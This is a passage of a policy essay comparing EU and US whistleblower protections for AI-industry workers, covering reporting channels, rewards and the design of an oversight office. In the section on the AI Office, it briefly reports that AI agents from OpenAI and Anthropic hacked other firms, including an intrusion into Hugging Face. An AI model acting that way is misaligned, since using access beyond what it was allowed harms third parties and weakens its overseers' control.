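Like most American whistleblower law, European law protects only reports of lawbreaking. But the AI Act makes a wider range of dangerous conduct illegal. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* lists the duties of model makers. All of them must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks," secure the models and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

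Suppose the company in the earlier example, which released a model despite tests showing that it could help someone make a biological weapon, sells that model in Europe. Its safety tester could report that the company had failed to reduce a systemic risk. That failure would breach the AI Act itself, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow a framework it wrote. The company could answer that its safeguards were adequate, but the tester would need only reasonable grounds for believing otherwise.

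The Commission also invites reports of other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. If a worker reports something harmful that she knows to be legal, the Office may consider her report, but the law may not protect her.

### What the Office can do

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained most of its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including the power to demand access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office's 36-person evaluation unit is small for a job that includes testing the world's most advanced models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $5 billion, the maximum fine would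 be $150 million, which is 150 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

The Office has started to use these powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information to model makers on August 24. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, though lawyers dispute how far the act reaches. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face had been public since July, so the inquiry is little evidence of how the Office would handle a confidential tip.

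Whistleblowers depend on the Office more than they would under some American laws. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four outside sources of information for enforcing the AI Act: whistleblowers' reports, a scientific panel's alerts, citizens' complaints, and complaints from companies that build on the models. The act gives citizens no right to sue over a breach, so if the Office ignores a good report, the whistleblower cannot take the case to court herself, whereas she could if she were reporting fraud against the US government.

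### The Whistleblower Directive

Protection against retaliation comes from a separate, older law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. It covers listed areas of EU law, including product safety, consumer protection and data privacy, in almost every industry.

The directive protects anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, freelancers, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants, former staff and people who work for suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and organizations that the whistleblower owns or works for. Its definition of retaliation includes canceling a contract for goods or services. An AI developer could therefore break the law by dropping an outside testing group because one of the group's researchers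 had gone to a regulator. Grassley's bill would not protect such groups.

The worker must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach within the directive's scope. She can report a breach that has not happened yet if it is very likely. She can also report conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. This could matter at AI companies, where a developer might run every required test but design the tests so that the model passes.

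A worker can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Governments must encourage internal reports where the company can deal with the problem and the worker sees no risk of retaliation, but workers who skip that step are still protected. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. Companies and national authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the worker what they are doing about it within three months, although an authority can take six months if it has good reason.

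The directive also protects a worker who goes to the press or the public, if one of these conditions applies:

- She reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage could be irreversible.
- She reasonably believes that an authority would expose her to retaliation or is unlikely to deal with the breach, perhaps because it is colluding with the company.

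The "Right to Warn" letter asked AI companies for something similar but left open who would decide that other processes had failed. The directive's three-month deadline partly settles this. The deadline may not work the same way for reports to the AI Office, because the directive defines external reporting as reporting to a national authority. A separate clause gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection "under the same conditions," and a court might have to decide whether that includes the right to go public after three months without a response.

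A worker who sues over retaliation must show that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. In the United States, even under the contributing-factor test, a worker must produce some evidence connecting the report to the dismissal. The directive's presumption has no time limit, whereas California's lasts only 90 days. Most European employers also need a valid reason to dismiss an established employee, unlike American employers under at-will employment, so they should usually have a reason on file. The directive requires governments to penalize people who knowingly report false information.

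Contracts are much less of an obstacle to reporting in the European Union than in the United States. A worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless she committed a separate crime such as hacking. No agreement, including one to arbitrate future disputes, can waive these rights. OpenAI's old exit agreements could not have barred a former employee in Paris from reporting a breach covered by the directive.

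### Eight months without protection

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) describes the article as a right to report infringements and be protected. But Article 87 took effect only on August 2, 2026, just over eight months after the reporting tool opened. Until then, users had to rely mainly on confidentiality, and the Commission warned them that they had no legal protection if their employer retaliated against them for breaking a nondisclosure agreement.

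The gap may have been narrower than it looked. The directive already covered product safety and data protection, so a report about an AI product that broke those laws could qualify. AIWI argues that the AI Act is itself a product safety law and that the directive covered it all along. That reading is plausible, but a worker who relied on it would have risked her job if it proved wrong. The Office also could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so she would have taken that risk for a report it might not act on for some time. Opening early did give the Office time to set up its procedures, and an anonymous channel with a clear warning is probably better than none.

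Lawmakers then changed the AI Act's timetable in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, six days before the protection was due to begin. The regulation postponed the main duties for some high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028. It did not amend Article 87, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* confirms that the act's remaining provisions still applied generally from August 2, 2026, so the protection began on schedule.

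The delay leaves workers with less to report. Until December 2027, an engineer whose company sells badly tested hiring software cannot report a breach of the high-risk rules, though she might be able to report a breach of data protection or discrimination law. The same regulation added a ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not built for this purpose if such images are foreseeable and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. An employee who knew that Grok could undress people in photographs would now have a specific breach to report.

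### A report from California

An engineer in San Francisco who works for an American company under a California contract might discover that the company sells an advanced model in Europe with weaker protection against theft than the AI Act requires. The act applies because the company sells the model in the EU, regardless of where it built the model. AIWI confirms that people outside the EU can use the reporting tool, so she can send her evidence to the AI Office, which can question her employer.

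If the company identifies and fires her, the directive will not protect her. Its protection depends on a working relationship governed by EU law, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch for the Future of Life Institute and AIWI. A colleague who does the same job in Dublin under an Irish contract is protected, whatever her citizenship, and so is someone who works outside the EU under an EU contract.

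The engineer has to rely on American law for protection, and it protects her report to Brussels poorly. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code does not cover reports of breaches of foreign law, and SB 53 does not protect reports to foreign authorities. The federal trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials either, so the company might both fire her and sue her over the documents.

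She could try to report the same facts in both places. If weak security also violated the company's published safety framework, it would break SB 53, and section 1102.5 would protect her for telling the attorney general. But the company might say it fired her for sending confidential files to a foreign government, not for contacting the attorney general, and a judge might well believe it.

AIWI suggests that some American workers could qualify for the SEC's protection if their company had misled its shareholders, and notes that reporting to the AI Office does not automatically forfeit that protection. To qualify, a worker would have to write to the SEC separately, before the company retaliated. For most American workers, the European tool's main protection is anonymity. One employee of a leading AI company told AIWI that a dedicated channel should let people "feel certain" that sharing information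 was authorized, but the European tool cannot give a worker in California that certainty.

Regulators often accept tips from people they cannot protect. The Hyundai engineer who flew to Washington lost his job in South Korea, and AIWI reports that about 20 percent of the SEC's awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States. A federal appeals court held in *Liu v. Siemens* (2014) that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation did not protect a foreign worker whose employer had fired him abroad. The American agencies could at least offer such people money, but the AI Office pays no rewards.

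### Uneven national laws and missing figures

Even within the EU, a worker's protection depends partly on where she works, because she usually has to sue under her country's version of the directive. Governments had until December 2021 to pass one. In March 2025 the EU's highest court ordered five countries to pay penalties for missing the deadline, including €34 million from Germany. Koivula and Koch report that every member state had a law by July 2025, but that the Commission had found faults in several, including gaps in the subjects they covered and problems with their measures against retaliation.

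Some national laws list the EU rules they cover, so they may need updating to include the AI Act. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, member states had not yet made these updates, and Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not designated a body to receive reports about AI. Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could pass the case to Brussels. A worker might therefore have to choose between the office that best understands her evidence and the one that offers the clearest legal protection.

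They also consider it unclear whether the protection covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. Some of the most serious warnings could concern such models, because developers test and use their most capable systems before selling them. The directive also leaves national security to the member states and excludes some reports about defense contracts, so a researcher worried about a military use of AI may be no better protected than one in the United States.

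The Commission's page for the tool does not disclose how many reports the Office has received, what happened to them or how many came from outside the EU. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that agencies regularly publish the number of cases, their outcomes and how long they took. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether three people are enough to handle the reports or whether the Office meets its own deadlines.

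Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, offer a rough way to judge the design in the meantime. They studied whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that a program works better if it pays rewards, protects people, accepts anonymous reports, gives advice and has enough staff and money. The European tool accepts anonymous reports and offers advice, and since August, workers covered by EU law have had legal protection when they use it. It pays no rewards, and whether it has enough staff is hard to judge without knowing how many reports it receives. Beri and Baker's cases include only people who came forward, so they are weaker evidence about what would persuade someone who has so far kept quiet.

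## What a channel for technology workers would need: the cases compared

The laws and proposals described so far differ most in whether they protect a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law, and whether the office receiving the report can do anything about the product.

| Regime | Who has protection | What they can report | Who receives it | What the recipient can do | Reward | Remedy for retaliation |
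|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of any federal, state or local law | Agencies, managers | Depends on the agency | None | Lost pay, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of public companies and some of their contractors | Listed frauds, breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | SEC can investigate and fine | None | Reinstatement, back pay |
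| Dodd-Frank | Workers who have written to the SEC | Securities violations | SEC | Investigate, fine, correct disclosures | 10–30% | Reinstatement, double back pay |
| Vehicle-safety law | Employees of carmakers, suppliers and dealerships | Defects, breaches of safety rules | NHTSA, employer | Order a recall, seek fines | Up to 30%, at NHTSA's discretion | Reinstatement, back pay |
| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors, agents | Fraud on the government | Justice Department, through a sealed suit | Join the suit or end it | 15–30% | Reinstatement, double back pay |
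| Federal contractor law (section 4712) | Employees of federal contractors and grant recipients | Lawbreaking tied to the contract, substantial and specific danger | Inspectors general, Congress, contract officials, some managers | Investigate, enforce the contract | None | Reinstatement, back pay |
| California SB 53 | Employees who manage critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks, breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, some colleagues | Seek fines for breaches | None | Legal fees, temporary court order, probably damages |
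| New York section 740 | Employees, former employees, many independent contractors | Lawbreaking, substantial and specific danger | Public bodies, supervisors | Attorney general can sue over lawbreaking | None | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, failure to respond to a danger | US attorney general, regulators, Congress, managers | No new powers | None | Reinstatement, double back pay |
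| EU directive and AI Act | Anyone with a working relationship under EU law | Breaches of listed EU law | AI Office, national authorities, sometimes the press | Demand access, restrict or withdraw a model, fine | None | Set by national law |

Only the vehicle-safety law both protects workers who report a lawful danger and sends their reports to an agency that can order a recall.

### A contract tester's warning

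Suppose a self-employed tester has a six-month contract with a private AI developer in San Francisco. The company plans to release a new model in two weeks. In 15 of 100 trials, the model gave her a workable plan for shutting down a hospital's computers when she asked for one. She thinks such an attack could kill a dozen patients. Her managers have read the results and told her the safeguards are good enough. The company has made no promises about how the model handles such requests, and the release would break no American law.

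California law does not protect her, because Section 1102.5 and SB 53 cover only employees. Even if she were an employee, SB 53 would not cover this danger, because the attack would kill too few people and a person would direct it.

Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and the False Claims Act would help her only if she could find a lie to investors, customers or the government. If Congress copied the vehicle-safety law for AI, her test results could count as evidence of a defect. But NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, so a regulator with the same powers would have to wait for the release. She might eventually earn an award, but the company could cancel her contract first, because the vehicle-safety law bans retaliation only against employees.

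Section 4712 does cover dangers that break no law. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how to make a government-led AI project safe, calls the section's wording promising. The tester would have a good argument for protection if she worked for a firm testing the model under the developer's federal contract, but she works for herself on a commercial product.

If she did the same job in New York, section 740 would probably protect her, and she has already told her employer, as it requires. But the attorney general could not stop a lawful release. Grassley's bill would also protect her, and its awkward condition about a "failure to appropriately respond" fits her case unusually well because her managers have dismissed the warning. She could write to a senator, who would have no duty to reply and no power to delay the model's release.

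She would be best off in Dublin with an Irish contract. The AI Act requires makers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks, so the danger might be unlawful there, and the AI Office could ask the company to restrict the model. She can send the Office the same report from San Francisco, but without European whistleblower protection.

Two weeks is very little time, even in Dublin. If the AI Office took the full three months it allows itself for a follow-up, the model would by then have been on sale for more than two months. No American recipient has a deadline for examining a report like hers.

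### A law for AI or for every industry

Sayidali and colleagues argue that a whistleblower law works best when legislators tailor it to the ways an industry keeps insiders quiet. A general statute is unlikely to mention tender offers, or the terms of service that let a developer cut off an outside tester's access to its models. A law for one industry is also easier to pass, because employers elsewhere have little reason to oppose it. It would have ample precedent, since Katyal counts more than fifty federal statutes with whistleblower provisions. Congress still hasn't passed a general law, even though more than thirty senators belong to a bipartisan whistleblower caucus, according to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*.

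Companies and agencies argue about which workers an industry law covers. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Senators Leahy and Grassley that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress took eight years to fix the subsidiary problem. An AI law would raise similar questions, such as whether it covers an engineer who works on the database that a model searches.

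Narrow laws also affect what the public learns. In *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?*, the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba (2023) points out that if a statute protects people who report financial fraud but not people who report data breaches, we will probably hear more about fraud than about breaches. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, who broke a nondisclosure agreement to tell the Guardian how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data. No statute would have protected him if the company had tried to enforce the agreement. An AI law might not have helped either, because his warning was mainly about how the company obtained and used people's data.

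The European Union combines the two approaches, with a general law to protect workers and a specialist office to receive reports about AI models. This seems like the better design, because a judge can decide whether an employer retaliated without knowing much about AI, but an official needs technical knowledge to decide whether a model is dangerous. Congress is more likely to pass the narrow law, which would still be worth having if it left broader state protections in place.

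### Danger or illegality

The best argument for protecting only reports of illegality is that an agency can usually act on a breach of the law, but may have nothing to enforce when the danger reported is lawful. For a related reason, a coalition that supported Grassley's bill opposed any deal that traded it for an end to state AI laws. Without those laws, the coalition wrote in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), workers would have fewer violations to report and less reason to expect enforcement.

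But the law can take years to catch up with a technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. It was unclear at first whether its practices were legal. By the time courts settled the question, newer services were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not rule against them until 2005. An engineer at one of those services could not have known in 2003 whether she was reporting a violation. An AI model may be obsolete in a fraction of the time the courts took to resolve these cases.

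A draft of the California policy report seemed to suggest, as a compromise, protecting reports of dangers that break no law if the company had violated its own policies. In their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the same lawyers warned that this would discourage companies from adopting strict policies. They preferred to focus on how serious and likely the risk is, and cited a federal law that protects railroad workers who report a "hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith.

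A danger standard needs to exclude baseless fears. Ganz and Koch would ask whether a reasonable person with similar expertise, in the same circumstances, would have believed the report. A computer security specialist would therefore have to meet a higher standard than a product designer who happened to see a worrying result. Legislators can decide separately whether to give an agency power to block a lawful product, which is a much bigger step than protecting the person who reports it.

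### Where to put the office

Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, with set procedures for handling and sharing what it receives. They argue that companies would benefit too, because officials would be less likely to leak trade secrets if everyone knew who was supposed to have them. Workers could be more confident that someone would use their evidence, and a government that set up the channel early would be better prepared for unforeseen risks.

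The Labor Department already investigates retaliation, so it is a sensible place for a fired tester to file a complaint, although OSHA's whistleblower team is shrinking. The department has no staff to test AI models, so it is poorly suited to evaluate her test results.

The FTC can sue companies that deceive customers. Bloch-Wehba wants Congress to add whistleblower protections to the FTC Act, partly because the agency cannot systematically check whether companies obey its orders, and insiders could report violations. These protections would work well when a company lies about safety. If a company is honest about a dangerous product, the FTC would have to interpret its power over unfair practices more broadly, and a court might reject that interpretation.

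State attorneys general can also sue, and New York's is already inviting reports and hiring staff to handle them. Other states may never hire anyone who can evaluate a model. Reports about one company could be scattered among several offices, none of which would see the pattern.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most relevant technical skills. It could try to reproduce the tester's 15 failures in 100 trials, which is probably what her report needs most. But it cannot give companies orders. It has tested models under voluntary agreements, and developers might cooperate less if it also took complaints from their staff. Bloch-Wehba suggested a hotline at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, or at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The White House office would be the least independent choice because its staff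 work directly for the president.

A new agency could have the right staff and powers from the start, but NHTSA took nine years just to write rules for a program Congress had already created. CAISI therefore looks like the best place to receive reports, with a duty to pass serious ones to an agency that can act on them. Congress would have to list CAISI explicitly as a protected recipient, since setting up a channel does not by itself protect the people who use it. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, the federal Office of Special Counsel considers it "untested" whether existing law protects civil servants who use their agencies' internal dissent channels.

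Some agency would also need the power to act against contracts that impede reports. In fiscal 2024, the SEC brought a record number of cases under its rule against impeding reports, one of which led to an $18 million penalty, according to Sayidali and colleagues. That is a much stronger deterrent than KBR's $130,000 fine. The FTC or the Labor Department could enforce a similar rule for AI companies, since CAISI does not enforce rules.

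The office itself need not be expensive. If it received 500 reports a year and spent an average of 20 hours on each, it would need 10,000 hours of work, or about six full-time experts. At $300,000 each, including overhead, they would cost $1.8 million a year. Testing the models would cost more, but the Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, and a reporting office could share CAISI's testers and equipment. The figures for reports, hours and cost per expert are guesses, and one person with an automated tool could multiply the number of reports, as two people did at the SEC.

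### What 30 whistleblowers did

An office is useful only if people report to it, and Beri and Baker tried to find out what makes them do so. They excluded cases before 1970 and drew 30 at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, and the other from Wikipedia. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 details about the person, the wrongdoing and what happened afterward. When the sources were unclear, Beri and Baker gave a range.

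| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organization they reported | At least 90% |
| Had some moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had some financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered career damage | 43–57% |
| Benefited in their career | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Made their first report outside the organization | 50% |
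| Made their last report outside the organization | At least 83% |

At least 43 percent feared retaliation, and at least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their report. An office that protects people but never seems to act on their reports would therefore remove only one of the main deterrents.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the sanction, as the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission do.
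2. Set sanctions high enough to outweigh what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.
3. Forbid retaliation, ideally with proactive enforcement.
4. Offer witness protection to people who receive threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips, either through a lawyer or online.
6. Use strong cybersecurity to protect whistleblowers' identities.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
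8. Publicize it through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust in it, for instance through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider an advice service for people deciding whether to report.

Most of these are sensible, but the 30 cases support some better than others. Every case in the sample is a successful report, and Beri and Baker gathered too little about silent colleagues to publish, so the study cannot show why some people spoke up and others didn't. If the silent colleagues were just as troubled by what they saw, for example, the 87 percent with moral motives would do little to explain why some people report.

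The lists also favor famous cases, and people who stay anonymous rarely become famous, so the 13 percent figure doesn't show how many AI workers would want anonymity. About 43 percent of the cases involved government organizations, and intelligence was the most common field. Few of those people could have had an AI engineer's pay or a large stake in a private company. The sample is also small, so even if the lists were representative, a finding of 57 percent from 30 cases would be consistent with a true rate from about 39 to 75 percent.

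Beri and Baker base their case for rewards mostly on economic theory, the SEC's record, and a review of experiments that found people more likely to report wrongdoing when they could earn a reward. Few people in the sample had financial motives, but this does not show that money is ineffective, because only four used a legal process that could have paid them.

### Paying for reports when there are no fines

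Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent unless the sanctions are themselves very high. In the economic model they cite, the best reward rises with what the company gains by breaking the law and with what the whistleblower loses by reporting it, and both may be very large in AI. The reward must still be smaller than the sanction. If a company paid a $1 million fine and the whistleblower received $1.5 million, the two could arrange a violation together and split the extra $500,000.

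There are also good reasons for caution about rewards. They might weaken people's moral reasons for reporting, though experiments on this have had conflicting results. Auditors may already have enough incentive to find problems. Beri and Baker warn that a very generous program could give companies an excuse to resist other rules, such as mandatory audits, so legislators might do better to expand rewards gradually.

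None of this helps the contract tester, because an award of 30 percent of the fine pays nothing when there is no fine. The government would need another source of money, and could charge the largest developers a fee, as New York will to fund its oversight of AI companies. If ten developers each paid $1 million a year, the fund could cover ten losses of $925,000, the same as the engineer's in the earlier example, and have $750,000 left for running costs. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the fee would be 0.2 percent of revenue.

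Deciding who deserved an award would be harder than it is for the SEC, which pays after it has won or settled a case. If a worker reported a danger that broke no law, there would be no case to win or settle. An official would have to decide whether the warning was correct and important, perhaps when the harm never occurred because someone heeded the warning. The prospect of an award might also tempt a tester to hide a fault from her manager until she had filed a claim.

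It would be simpler to compensate people for losses they can document, such as salary and legal fees while a retaliation case is pending. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which published Ganz and Koch's guide, already offers grants for legal defense. A public fund could do the same on a larger scale and reserve rewards for reports that lead to fines.

### The press as a last resort

The strongest reason to protect only confidential reports to the government is that a worker who gives a journalist details of a dangerous capability cannot control who else learns them. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosure in the United States for a different reason, which is that such protection would be unprecedented. In the same month, both signed Gitau and colleagues' proposal to add this protection, with conditions, to Grassley's bill. The proposal is more convincing, since federal employees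 already have some protection when they speak to the press.

Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) objects that American law punishes workers for choosing the wrong audience. Past technology cases give this objection some support. OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements and Microsoft's changes to Copilot Designer both followed press coverage. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a September 2026 Semafor report that three senators were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, motivated largely by an Anthropic researcher's public resignation. Confidential reports in AI have no comparable record of results, though successful ones might never become public.

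Gitau and colleagues argue that protecting public warnings could let legislators regulate companies more lightly, because the public would hear quickly if something went wrong. This approach would place a heavy burden on individual workers, and a warning in a newspaper does not stop a release. But the threat of publicity would give a government office a reason to respond to workers' reports.

The best rule is probably a deadline. If the office has not responded within a set time, the worker could tell the press that she reported a serious danger and what kind of danger it was, but not how to reproduce it. Europe's three-month deadline is reasonable for most reports. The contract tester would need an answer before the release, so the office might have to give urgent reports a first response within a few days.

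### Leaks, false alarms and politics

Employers can fairly object that an office holding several developers' secrets would attract spies. Much of the danger depends on what the office collects. The tester could describe her results and identify the relevant files, and officials could then inspect the model on the company's premises, so the office would rarely need a copy of the model's weights. Some risk would remain, but workers with no trusted recipient may take their evidence somewhere much less secure.

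Some reports will be mistaken. Of the 500 reports in the earlier example, suppose 25 describe a real and serious danger. If reviewers recognize 90 percent of those and wrongly accept 5 percent of the other 475, they will uphold about 23 true reports and 24 false ones. An upheld report would then be slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though the reviewers were fairly accurate. A second, independent review of the upheld reports, with the same error rates, would leave about 20 true reports and one false one. The office should therefore test the model again after a first finding, before announcing the finding or penalizing anyone.

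Beri and Baker add that false reports weaken a program mainly when they succeed, because a company that expects a fine whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it. Malice is a poor guide to which reports are false. At least a third of the whistleblowers in their sample had a grudge, yet their reports had succeeded. An office can penalize people who knowingly lie, as European countries must, without requiring every worker to prove that she has no grudge.

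An agency without technical staff might clear a dangerous model because the company's engineers sounded confident, and the company could then cite the decision against the next person who complained. Ganz and Koch would require agencies to have AI experts, or ready access to them, and to meet deadlines for replying. Hiring experts is difficult because many of the people best able to judge a report work for the developers or own their shares. Borrowing testers from universities would help, provided they had no financial stake in the company or its competitors.

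Political misuse is harder to prevent. An administration could use a weak report to harass a developer it disliked, or ignore a strong one about a developer that supplied its military. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that systems for checking compliance with AI rules can concentrate information and power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement. A domestic office could send each serious report to an inspector general and to the senior members of both parties on a congressional committee. That would make a report harder to suppress, but it would also give more people a chance to leak it. Keeping state channels open would give workers another place to report if the federal office stopped doing its job.

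### Bloch-Wehba's doubts about relying on insiders

Bloch-Wehba (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, supports broader protections but thinks whistleblowing will always be an incomplete source of information. Technology companies control almost everything outsiders know about them, so regulators and the public have come to rely on leaks. What they learn depends on which workers decide to speak, and companies have wide discretion over how to respond.

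Those workers are not a representative group. Bloch-Wehba explains that someone with savings can risk a lawsuit more easily than someone without them. She also cites research suggesting that women are more likely than men to report wrongdoing and more likely to suffer retaliation for it. The public may therefore hear least about the problems that only vulnerable workers see. Protection and financial help would reduce this bias, but an office that waited for reports would still know nothing about a company where no one came forward.

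She also worries that whistleblowers encourage what political scientists call "fire alarm" oversight, in which lawmakers respond to complaints, rather than "police patrol" oversight, in which they regularly inspect a sample of activity. Lawmakers may then focus on the latest scandal at the expense of broader measures, such as a comprehensive privacy law. The Senate negotiations that followed one researcher's resignation fit her description, although a law prompted by a scandal can still be good.

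Her argument supports combining a reporting channel with routine inspections, audits and published test results, because each can expose faults in the others. An auditor who sees only the documents a company selects may miss a test that a worker knows about, and a regulator with regular test results can tell more quickly whether a worker's warning is plausible. Baker and colleagues similarly include whistleblower programs among six ways to check compliance with international agreements. They consider such programs simple enough to start soon, but uncertain in effect because a violation may involve only a few loyal people. At an AI company, the contract tester might be the only person outside that group who had seen the results.
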